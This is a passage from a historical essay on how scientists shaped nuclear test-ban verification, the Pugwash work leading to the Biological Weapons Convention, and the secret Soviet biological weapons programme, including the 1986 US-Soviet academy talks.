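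The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to restrain weapons development. The American military chiefs supported it on condition that extensive underground testing continued, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Better seismology alone would probably not have produced a complete ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved one even with an agreed number of inspections. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the US government had wanted in 1963, but the two governments still did not agree to stop testing.

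### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and during the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. The accusations depended on how much American analysts corrected for the difference between the two countries' test sites. Van der Vink and Paine report in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that in 1977 a scientific panel advising the Air Force recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, legal explosions near the limit looked like violations.

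Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in the summer of 1985 and said that verification would not be an obstacle to a ban. In May 1986 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attended an Academy workshop in Moscow on verifying a test ban. There Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly run seismic stations near both countries' main test sites. Velikhov obtained his government's approval within six days, and he and the NRDC's chairman signed an agreement on 28 May.

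In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) credits Velikhov and Mikhail Sadovsky, director of the Institute of Physics of the Earth, with "great political courage". Sadovsky had been one of the Soviet experts who disputed the cavity theory in 1959. The two men may well have taken a risk, but their proposal also suited Gorbachev's policy.

The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and American university seismologists set up the first station on 9 July. By the end of August there were three stations with Soviet and American staff, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. The stations recorded background noise, earthquakes, industrial explosions and American tests in Nevada. A P-wave weakens by the same amount whichever way it travels between two sites, so recordings made in Kazakhstan of Nevada tests could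 help correct the American estimates of Soviet yields. Cochran's early results were consistent with Soviet compliance. The project also recorded a ten-ton chemical explosion from 650 kilometres away (Physics Today, 1989).

Both governments limited the work. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the military required the stations to shut down around each test. An officer flew in to seal the instruments, and because of delays in restarting them, the stations were off about half the time. The Soviet government did give the Americans advance notice of its tests for the first time. The stations therefore could not measure the explosions, but they showed that foreign scientists could work near the test site.

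The Reagan administration, which opposed a test ban, granted an export licence for the equipment in little more than a week. But it would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed stations in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a measuring system it favoured. The Soviets refused, and their visas allowed them only seven days in the United States. American scientists set up temporary instruments in Nevada without them.

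In 1987 the White House complained that seismologists lacked data from the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve government-run stations there. A consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey still agreed on a joint network with the Soviet Academy in April 1988. Van der Vink worked for that consortium and Paine for the NRDC, so their account of the administration's motives comes from its opponents.

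### The Joint Verification Experiment

CORRTEX uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The cable must be installed before the explosion, so the method cannot detect a secret test. In August and September 1988 each government let the other's specialists use this kind of close-range measurement on an explosion at its own test site.

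CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, according to press reports. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that the country's seismic instruments, far from the site, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. CORRTEX had a stated uncertainty of about 30 per cent, and both figures fell within it, so the difference did not prove that seismology was better. American officials readily accepted that a reading slightly over the limit was not a violation, though they had been much less forgiving of Soviet tests.

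### A monitoring network before a treaty

Seismologists from many countries had meanwhile been designing a worldwide system. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after an experts' meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve little. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a standing Group of Scientific Experts, with members from the Western and Eastern blocs and from neutral countries. A Chinese expert had joined by 1986. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by an Italian member, describes the group's task as specifying the stations, the data links and the centres that would analyse the data.

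At first each station was to send a short report of every signal by telex, with full recordings available on request. The group tested the system worldwide in 1984 and 1991 and began a third trial in 1995, in which more than 50 countries took part. Centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from the first two trials, mainly on natural earthquakes. This probably helped a great deal, because no government needs to keep an earthquake secret. The experts could compare methods for years without the accusations of cheating they had made almost at once in 1959.

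The group also benefited from data that did not depend on what either side said. Norway and the United States had built a large seismic station in south-eastern Norway, and after the Cold War researchers compared its recordings with American and Soviet test records. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the station had picked up every test in those records. Such data could also clear a rival of a suspected violation. On 1 August 1986, during Gorbachev's halt to testing, Western scientists recorded a disturbance near the Soviet test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Peter Smith of Britain's Open University reported that researchers, including staff of the British Ministry of Defence, had concluded from distant recordings that it was an earthquake. But their paper did not appear until 1989, and a government that suspected a violation might not wait three years.

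The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and adopted a monitoring network based on the group's work. The network has 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, along with instruments that detect sound waves and radioactive material. Richards and Zavales estimate that the primary stations can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, which corresponds to well below one kiloton for an unmuffled explosion. The treaty still had not entered into force thirty years later. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation building the network, describes its task as ensuring that verification is ready when the treaty takes effect.

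## The Pugwash study groups and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biologists who wanted to ban germ weapons had more trouble with verification than seismologists, who could monitor foreign nuclear test sites from their own countries. A germ weapons laboratory gives off no signal that a distant instrument can detect, and most of its equipment would look normal in a vaccine factory. The biologists' task was easier in one respect, because no army in the 1960s relied on germs as it relied on nuclear warheads. Their efforts helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

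The fullest account of Pugwash's role is Perry Robinson's 1998 history of its work on chemical and biological warfare (CBW). He took part in all but the first ten years of that work, and several of the colleagues he credits commented on his drafts. He relies on published records where he can and calls his conclusions tentative.

### The 1959 conference

In August 1959, 26 people met in the village of Pugwash to discuss chemical and biological weapons. According to Perry Robinson, it was the first time since the Cold War began that experts on the subject from East and West had met. Earlier that decade, during the Korean War, China and North Korea had accused the United Nations forces of spreading disease, and the Soviet Union had vetoed a US proposal for the Red Cross to investigate. The US Army's Chemical Corps had also begun a publicity campaign to present these weapons as effective and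 humane.

Thibault, Lwoff and colleagues (1959) published the conference's statement in *Nature* as *Pugwash International Conference of Scientists*. The participants wanted every state to join the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. The United States had not joined. They also called on governments to end official secrecy in microbiology, toxicology and related fields, and proposed a United Nations scientific body that could investigate accusations impartially.

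Supporters of openness argued that a secret laboratory makes a rival suspicious even if it only develops vaccines. But openness can also help someone who wants a weapon. Guthrie (2025), in *The control of biological weapons and the work of the Pugwash Conferences*, notes that openness about past programmes has made people more confident that those programmes are over, but adds that publishing information should increase security rather than reduce it.

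Mikhail Dubinin, a Soviet chemist long involved in his country's preparations for chemical war, was unusually open in his conference paper. It estimated how poisonous a new class of nerve agents was to humans, when Western governments still classified even the identity of these chemicals. The US Army did not publish its own estimates for about another twenty years. Perry Robinson calls Dubinin's act remarkable. It may also have been brave, though Dubinin had probably cleared the paper with somebody in Moscow, and Pavlichenko, the presumed KGB officer, was also at the conference.

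The participants were gloomy about verification and wrote that inspection for chemical and biological weapons seemed "incomparably more difficult" than for nuclear ones. They did not recommend any further work, and Pugwash did little on the subject for the next four years.

### A group of their own

The physicists who dominated Pugwash tended to treat biological weapons as a minor part of the nuclear problem. In 1962 a Pugwash working group agreed that the procedures for eliminating nuclear weapons would also be adequate for chemical and biological ones. This was wrong, because a small laboratory can grow microbes. Perry Robinson thinks a separate group appealed to people who wanted to escape the physicists' way of thinking and the speech-making at the big conferences. The private US–Soviet talks on nuclear arms were also the wrong place to discuss biological weapons, because many countries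 might be able to make them.

The idea for the group came partly from the Eastern bloc. At the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, Ivan Málek of the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences and Karel Raška, a Czechoslovak official at the World Health Organization (WHO), warned that biological weapons were easier to obtain than nuclear ones and very hard to defend against. They called for disarmament talks. On the beach, Málek and five others discussed an existing inspection system. Since 1959 the Western European Union, a defence alliance, had been sending a small team on voluntary visits to laboratories in its member states to look at production records and research trends. The six wanted to try this in a few Western, Eastern and neutral countries. They included Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the WHO who led Pugwash's work on biological weapons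 for decades.

Sixteen participants in the 1964 conference at Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, turned this into a plan for a study group. Dubinin raised doubts about their report at the closing session, then revised it with Málek, Kaplan and another Soviet participant. Some members also had doubts. John Humphrey, a British immunologist, suspected that physicists worried too much about germ warfare because they did not understand it. He expected even a successful inspection scheme to be more useful as a political gesture than as a barrier to war.

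The study group met seven times between 1964 and 1969, and 64 people from 16 countries attended at least once. In October 1965 members met in Stockholm to plan the trial inspections, which had attracted interest in Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Denmark and Austria. An official from the Western European Union's agency advised them on the questionnaires each laboratory should complete before a visit. They also planned joint research on quick methods of detecting and identifying microbes. Every country needed such methods for defence and public health, and if scientists developed them openly together, armies would have less reason to develop them in secret.

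Pugwash had little money for research, but Sweden was founding the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to celebrate 150 years of peace. SIPRI opened in July 1966 with biological weapons as one of its main subjects, and it took over both projects. Carl-Göran Hedén, a Swedish bacteriologist from the study group, directed the detection research and the trial inspections in several parts of Europe. By January 1969 the study group had not met for some time because, as Rotblat explained in a letter from Pugwash (1969), SIPRI was doing most of its work.

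SIPRI also hired Perry Robinson, then a trainee patent lawyer, to organise a symposium in 1968. He stayed to work on a six-volume study of CBW, and from late 1968 SIPRI sent draft chapters to the diplomats negotiating in Geneva. It told its writers to imagine a technical adviser to the Egyptian delegation as their reader, because rich countries could do this research themselves.

### Germs before gas

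Biologists had to decide whether to seek a ban on biological weapons alone or to insist on banning chemical weapons too. The study group's report from Trieste in April 1965 (Pugwash, 1965) made a case for each. The members wrote that chemical and biological agents form a "continuous spectrum" from the mildly disabling to the deadly, so breaking the restraint on any of them might lead to the use of all. Yet they confined their discussion to biological weapons, which could eventually rival nuclear weapons in killing power and would be cheaper to make. They thought biological weapons were so far good enough only for limited military use, so there was still time to stop their development.

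That October the group decided to keep excluding chemical weapons. Armies had held those for decades, and the members did not expect to negotiate limits on them quickly. SIPRI later favored a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and SIPRI believed that a treaty on biological weapons alone would appear to condone chemical warfare. Because the Soviet bloc also wanted a single treaty, many people saw SIPRI as anti-Western.

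The group's choice looks better in hindsight. Governments finished the biological treaty in 1971 but didn't finish the chemical one until 1992, so a combined treaty might have left both kinds of weapon without a ban for another twenty years. The objection still had some effect, since the BWC also covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and commits its members to negotiate on chemical weapons.

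### London and Washington

The British government was the first to propose separating biological from chemical weapons. At a cabinet meeting on 12 July 1968, the disarmament minister, Fred Mulley, said that progress on chemical weapons was difficult because the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol. The British hoped that a biological treaty would make it awkward for the Americans to stay outside the Protocol, which the United States ratified in 1975. Ministers in contact with SIPRI had heard about the trial inspections and received encouragement for their plan. But Mulley's argument was about American policy, and the draft treaty that Britain presented in 1969 did not provide for routine inspections. The trials evidently had not persuaded the British government that inspection would work.

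In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson says he began studying the subject in the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons centre, he asked why it made anthrax, and an officer replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so developing a cheap substitute that others could copy was against American interests.

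For several years few officials paid attention. Kramer (1966), in *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, reports that Meselson and his Harvard colleague John Edsall meanwhile protested publicly, collecting over 5,000 scientists' signatures on a letter asking President Johnson to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam.

Then Meselson's friend Henry Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser. Perry Robinson traces Kissinger's interest to May 1967, when Meselson introduced him to serious thinking about limiting biological weapons while both were at Pugwash workshops in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia. Meselson remembers driving Kissinger around at a Pugwash meeting in Europe, but also that they worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard, ate lunch in the same kitchen and attended the same monthly arms control seminar. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston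 airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Pugwash may have started their conversation, but the two Americans had little need of an East–West organisation to continue it.

### Why Nixon gave up the weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defensive research. He extended this to toxins in February 1970.

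One explanation is that the weapons had little military value. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble finding a branch of the armed forces that wanted them, because commanders could not predict their effects. But *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years. The weapons may have worked in trials and still added little to an arsenal that included nuclear warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the weapons as an option, though Meselson jokingly suggests that they would have objected to giving up almost anything.

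Declassified records provide better evidence for the influence of protest. On 30 April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked Kissinger for a review of policy on chemical and biological weapons, and warned that the administration would face growing criticism over them. Kissinger ordered the review four weeks later. Nixon gave up weapons that American forces were not using. His decision did not satisfy the protesters, because those forces continued to use herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

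Laird's role also supports an explanation based on bureaucratic politics. As the civilian defence secretary, he was willing to end a programme that the Chiefs wanted to keep, so the president did not have to overrule the whole Pentagon. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) introduces a case study that credits international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors together. That seems right for the November decision. Laird's memorandum suggests that the review would have taken place without Meselson, who gave a good argument to people already looking for a reason to end the programme.

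Meselson's influence on the toxin decision is easier to see. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, Laird wanted to keep only those that chemists could synthesise, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. Kissinger recommended Laird's position. Meselson had sent Kissinger a paper in favour of renouncing all toxins, and the surviving copy has notes by Kissinger's assistant. Nixon chose to renounce them all.

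According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that only one section had mattered to Nixon, on "the authority and credibility of the president". In it, Meselson had quoted a newspaper editorial's question about how a president could give up nerve gas and keep botulism. Meselson told this story at 94, more than fifty years later, and he is its hero. But he admits that the section contained no science and that he would not normally have written it. If the story is true, Nixon took a scientist's advice because of a political argument that required no scientific expertise.

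### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union and its allies insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons until March 1971, when they agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. In August the two superpowers presented identical drafts, and states began signing the treaty in April 1972. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

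The study group had spent years on verification, which the negotiators left out. By February 1971, when Pugwash held a symposium in Geneva on detecting microbes, governments were already deciding against serious verification. Perry Robinson says only that Washington and Moscow accepted this for different reasons. The Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States had already renounced the weapons on its own, so it gave up nothing more by signing, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find a small hidden programme.

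The arguments for the ban also made inspection seem less urgent, since someone who believes that biological weapons are nearly useless has little reason to worry about cheating. But Meselson and the study group had warned that these weapons might become cheap and as deadly as nuclear ones. A cheat could then gain a great deal, so a government that believed the warning should have wanted inspectors much more.

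Meselson still thinks a treaty is worth having even without verification, and credits the reasoning to a friend who was a Soviet negotiator on chemical weapons. When a committee discusses starting a secret programme, somebody from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. A leader caught lying to another leader may lose agreements that matter more than the weapon. A norm could plausibly restrain a government this way, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

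### The missing Soviet biologists

At least two of the Soviet participants in 1959, the microbiologist Aleksandr Imshenetsky and the virologist Anatoly Smorodintsev, had the relevant expertise. However, the three Soviets among the twelve study group members listed in the Trieste report were Dubinin, General Nikolai Talensky and the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov. They could discuss strategy and chemical defence, but none of them knew from his own work what a Soviet microbiology institute did.

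The organisers tried to recruit others. The Meselson Archive's *1965*, an index of Meselson's correspondence, includes a letter he wrote that February to Millionshchikov about preventing the preparation and use of biological weapons. Viktor Zhdanov, who directed the Institute of Virology in Moscow, had told Kaplan that a planning meeting would be useful. In June Zhdanov (1965) wrote to Meselson that he had found Meselson's Pugwash paper "very interesting". The letter is friendly, and in it Zhdanov also thanked Meselson for passing on a manuscript of his own, but he did not comment on the paper's proposals.

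The steering committee, which chose the topics and guests, had no Soviet scientist until 1974, two years after governments signed the BWC. The first was Oleg Reutov, a chemist, and by then the group was working on chemical weapons. Perry Robinson ranks the Soviet Union and Russia fourth among countries by hours spent on Pugwash's CBW work, but his estimate covers the whole period from 1959 to 1998.

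By Haas's criteria, the Western members and a few Czechoslovaks probably formed a small epistemic community. They shared a fear that germ weapons would spread, a theory about secrecy and a policy they wanted to test. Soviet scientists signed some of the same statements, but there is little evidence that Soviet biologists held these beliefs or argued for them at home. When Perry Robinson asks whether the BWC would have come about without the scientists' contacts, he names two policy-makers, Kissinger and Mulley, but nobody in Moscow. The missile defence talks of the same years at least included Soviet scientists with access to their leaders.

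The trials could not make up for this, because the organisers planned them for small European countries and hoped that the great powers would follow a successful example. Even a perfect result in Denmark or Czechoslovakia would not have opened the Soviet laboratories.

### Chemical weapons and the group of 2025

The chemical weapons study group held 25 meetings between 1974 and 1992, with 312 people from 38 countries. The group used the same method as the biologists, and this time governments adopted it. Members made trial visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States, Sweden, Switzerland and, in 1987, East Germany. They wanted to find out how an inspector could confirm, without learning a factory's commercial secrets, that it was not making weapons. Negotiators later encouraged governments to hold their own trial inspections, and the study group helped compare the results.

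The group gave experts from both blocs somewhere to meet when official talks were going badly. In Pugwash (1982), Kaplan called it the only forum where they could discuss the subject privately and without inhibition. By 1992, members of the national negotiating teams outnumbered the other participants. The following year, states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an international inspectorate in The Hague. Perry Robinson finds it hard to imagine that the group had no influence on the treaty, but says nobody can yet measure that influence. He gives Pugwash more credit for making the goal respectable, which Western officials had often mocked in the late 1960s.

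Chemical companies also wanted the treaty. Meselson recalls that Monsanto and DuPont each released an employee to help design inspection procedures, partly to improve the industry's reputation and partly to protect its interests. The drug industry was less helpful in the negotiations to add verification to the BWC, which began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Meselson blames the American drug makers' association, which he says opposed factory visits without asking its members. After the United States had pulled out, the head of the drug company Merck told him over lunch that he would have welcomed inspectors, but one executive's opinion does not show what the industry would have accepted.

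Pugwash's work on these weapons stopped in the early 2010s, and its council later decided to revive it. The new working group first met online on 3 October 2025, with more than 75 people. Guthrie showed them six problems that Pugwash had listed before the BWC negotiations began and that are still open, including how to tell defensive research from offensive research and who should sit on an inspection team.

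Several participants wanted the group to give priority to verifying compliance with the BWC. President Trump had just proposed a verification system at the United Nations that would use artificial intelligence, and Russian officials had expressed interest. Pugwash's report of the meeting records doubts about the proposal's substance and about how such a system could recognise suspicious activity in an industry where so much legitimate work looks similar. Some participants suggested that governments begin with voluntary trial inspections, much as the study group had in 1965. The treaty's members met again in Geneva in August 2026 to discuss strengthening it, and their next review conference is due in 2027.

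## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet government decided to build what became by far the world's largest biological weapons programme while its diplomats were finishing the text of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The programme violated the treaty from March 1975, when the treaty took effect, until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Some of the country's leading biologists promoted the programme, while others met American colleagues in the 1980s to discuss strengthening the ban and agreed with them about almost everything.

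*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws largely on interviews that Zilinskas and a colleague held with people who had worked in the programme. The programme's records are still secret, and even the managers they interviewed had no access to the leadership's discussions. His evidence is therefore stronger on how the programme worked than on why the leaders wanted it.

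### Ovchinnikov and the promise of weapons

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was small, and some in the Defence Ministry thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak. In the 1930s Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, had used doctored data to convince Stalin that he could double or triple harvests, and with Stalin's backing his theories displaced genetics in teaching and research. Some geneticists survived by taking jobs under false pretences in physics and chemistry institutes. Lysenko lost his influence in 1964, but his followers kept many senior posts. In the early 1970s, when American researchers were learning to combine genes from different organisms, most Soviet microbiologists didn't understand molecular biology.

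Yuri Ovchinnikov was a gifted chemist who joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties. He was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's highest committee. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov feared that the West's lead in biology would become impossible to close, and decided that the quickest way to get money was to stress what genetic engineering could do for the military. According to a possibly apocryphal story, Ovchinnikov said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

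The evidence for what Ovchinnikov did is second-hand. Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, said that Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that the country needed the new biology for weapons. Pasechnik said the letter was modelled on one that a physicist wrote in 1938 urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. He heard this from friends in the Academy and never saw Ovchinnikov's letter. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his colleague interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person behind the expansion. Several added that he had little interest in weapons and wanted political power and control over research money.

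Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who ran the weapons programme from the 1950s until 1985. Brezhnev's Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the General Staff, where Smirnov faced critics who said his programme produced nothing. Ovchinnikov's biology gave Smirnov an answer to them. Cross's observation that experts have more influence when they can reach the top decision-makers applies equally to those who want a weapon and those who want to ban one.

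### One secret decree and one open one

In 1971 a top-secret decree gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and microbiology enterprise but reported to a directorate of the General Staff. In 1974 the government issued an open decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so new biological institutes needed no special explanation. The open decree also funded a good deal of real civilian science, which was probably what Ovchinnikov had wanted from the start.

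In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) writes that the Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of 1971. The superpowers had presented identical draft treaties a few months earlier, and they signed the treaty a few months later. Leitenberg, who carried out the interviews with Zilinskas, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in the Defence, Agriculture and Health ministries and in Biopreparat. Seven or eight of them were standby factories, meant to start production if the leadership expected a major war.

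Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director for science, estimated that the programme employed about 70,000 people, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Biopreparat had some 40,000 of them, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers, while the Defence Ministry's five institutes had roughly 15,000 and the Academy of Sciences only hundreds. These figures are one man's estimate and include a great many technicians, but thousands of trained scientists must still have done work that their government had promised not to do.

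Zilinskas lists several reasons why the leadership agreed. The General Staff worried about a war with China and believed that the United States was ahead in the nuclear competition. Soviet officers tended to copy any new American technology. Brezhnev was negotiating better relations with Washington, and is quoted as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the country would "continue massive military programs" in the meantime. The programme also had a good chance of staying secret, which mattered more once the Soviet Union had signed a treaty that banned it.

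### How officials dealt with the ban inside the laboratories

The government classified the illegal programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, which were legal. Access required a special "F" clearance, which very few officers or officials had in the early years. Zilinskas illustrates how well this secrecy worked with interviews about military strategy that American researchers held with former senior Soviet planners between 1990 and 1993. The words "biology" and "biological" appear nowhere in the two volumes that resulted.

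The programme could not be hidden from the people who worked in its secret laboratories, so the KGB gave them a reason to carry on. All the former laboratory scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been required to attend briefings where officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism, but others may well have believed it. The Soviet government had been accusing the United States of germ warfare almost continuously since 1949, according to CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era*, and Leitenberg says that all the accusations were fabricated.

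The briefings claimed that the United States had cheated first, so a scientist could believe that both countries ought to give up biological weapons and still work on them.

American openness did little to correct the story. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former US weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 a US Army journal had published an article speculating about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have been a sign of official approval, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers drew that conclusion.

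### The American deception

The United States also helped the KGB's case directly. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American work on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that a secret offensive programme was continuing. One of their channels appears to have been Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who was working for the Americans. Garthoff (2000) asks in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence was being "a little too clever". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by mid-year.

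Moscow was therefore receiving these reports while its leaders were deciding whether to expand the programme. Leitenberg nevertheless concludes that the deception did not affect their decision. He bases this on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists in the programme, and notes that Soviet intelligence never found the fictitious American laboratories. The Central Committee papers he obtained don't mention the operation, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and are unlikely to explain a decision made in 1971. Because so few people knew how the leadership decided, the interviews cannot rule out that the deception influenced the decision.

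Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge the operation more harshly in the history they wrote together. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' notice of that book, quotes them as calling the operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in American cheating. This is compatible with Leitenberg's conclusion. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to want the programme and would probably have pressed for it without any false reports. But an officer who told scientists in the 1970s that the Americans were cheating may have believed it, since the Americans had given him grounds to.

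### The academies meet in Ovchinnikov's institute

On 8 and 9 October 1986, days before Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, delegations from the American and Soviet academies of sciences met in Moscow to discuss biological weapons. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, president of Rockefeller University, led the Americans. The meeting took place at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry. Its director, Ovchinnikov, was abroad and had asked a colleague, Evgeny Sverdlov, to chair the Soviet side.

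The National Academy of Sciences' confidential minutes (1986) describe a very friendly meeting. Both delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons were extremely dangerous, that they had "no rational military utility for a superpower", and that governments should prevent their development. Lederberg said he had always advised his own government against them, and believed that any informed medical scientist "would speak with the same voice". The delegations' host, who was absent, had probably advised his government in favour of them fifteen years earlier.

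Several Soviet delegates described their laboratories and invited the Americans to visit. Sverdlov argued that such contacts would help scientists judge accusations against one another. He gave the example of a charge that Alexander Rich, a biologist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was developing biological weapons. Sverdlov would be able to discount the charge if he and Rich were often in touch, but could not judge it if they were strangers.

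Friendship between scientists might plausibly defuse a false alarm in this way, but it could just as easily lead them to dismiss a true accusation, and in 1986 the accusations against the Soviet Union were true. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) charged that Moscow was maintaining an offensive programme in violation of the treaty. According to ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare*, a Wall Street Journal series had alleged that laboratories under Ovchinnikov's direction were studying military uses of genetics. An American who knew and liked the staff of his institute would have found the allegation harder to believe.

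The Soviet side was keenest on joint research. Andrei Mirzabekov, a molecular biologist, said Washington could take a first step towards building confidence by relaxing its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology. Biologists who had lived through Lysenko's time had legitimate reasons to ask for this, but the managers of the weapons programme also stood to benefit because they needed the same techniques.

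### The lecture on Sverdlovsk

The Americans' one specific grievance concerned an anthrax outbreak that killed dozens of people in the spring of 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

On the second day Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist who had flown to Sverdlovsk to treat the victims, lectured the two delegations for two hours. He showed autopsy slides, described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and said that most of the patients had caught the disease from infected meat sold on the black market. The Soviet scientists listened with as much interest as the Americans. Some of them said they had learned about the outbreak only while preparing for the meeting.

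The next day Nikiforov and his assistant, Olga Yampolskaya, answered questions for another two hours. In notes dated 12 October, Lederberg (1986) wrote that he had "very little doubt" the two doctors were describing an epidemic of intestinal anthrax whose victims they had personally treated. He thought the US government would be very imprudent to keep citing the deaths as proof of a treaty violation.

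He was wrong about the epidemic, but he did not rely on the doctors to establish what the military laboratory did. They could not tell him, and soldiers who fell ill would probably have gone to a different hospital. He wanted to know whether the Soviet government would accept some form of inspection at the laboratory.

### Who in the room knew

Lederberg found that the Soviet delegates had very little background in the subject, apart from Valentin Ustinov of the Foreign Ministry. Ustinov told him that he and a colleague had briefed the group about a week earlier. One delegate, the virologist Sergei Drozdov, said he was glad to learn that the BWC existed. The Soviet Union had signed it fourteen years before. These details suggest that most of the scientists were sincere, because people who had rehearsed a deception would probably have shown more knowledge of the treaty.

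Their surroundings suggest otherwise. In an interview that Zilinskas quotes, a later director of the same institute praised Ovchinnikov for persuading the leadership to take "biosecurity" seriously. He said that five Academy institutes, including his own, were among those chosen to carry out three decrees on the subject from the secret era, the first in 1973. He presented the work as protection against threats, while Zilinskas treats it as part of the weapons programme. Leitenberg also says that a small group of senior academicians helped to maintain the programme. None of this proves that Sverdlov or anyone else at the table knew about the programme, because an institute can do research for a secret customer without most of its staff knowing what it is for.

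Others present may have known more. Two unnamed men, introduced as experts on the subject, sat in for the physicist Roald Sagdeev, who missed most of the meeting. Oleg Lisov of the Defence Ministry said nothing for two days. Lederberg noticed his dour expression but reasonably drew no conclusion from it.

Even the diplomats may have known little. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalls that the Foreign Ministry later had to report the location of the Sverdlovsk laboratory to the United Nations, but the Defence Ministry refused to give it the coordinates. A Soviet diplomat, Nikita Smidovich, took Meselson outside in Geneva and asked whether he could supply the coordinates, which the CIA had given him.

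The delegations met again in Washington in May 1988 and visited the Army's medical laboratory at Fort Detrick. The American minutes of the meeting (National Academy of Sciences, 1988) describe the Soviet scientists as "just beginning their exposure to these issues". If so, the talks did not include the Soviet experts on biological weapons, who were working in laboratories that no foreigner could enter. Lederberg had advised his government during the BWC negotiations, while his Soviet counterparts were distinguished biologists whose government had only recently introduced them to the subject.

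### A proposal for inspectors and a defector

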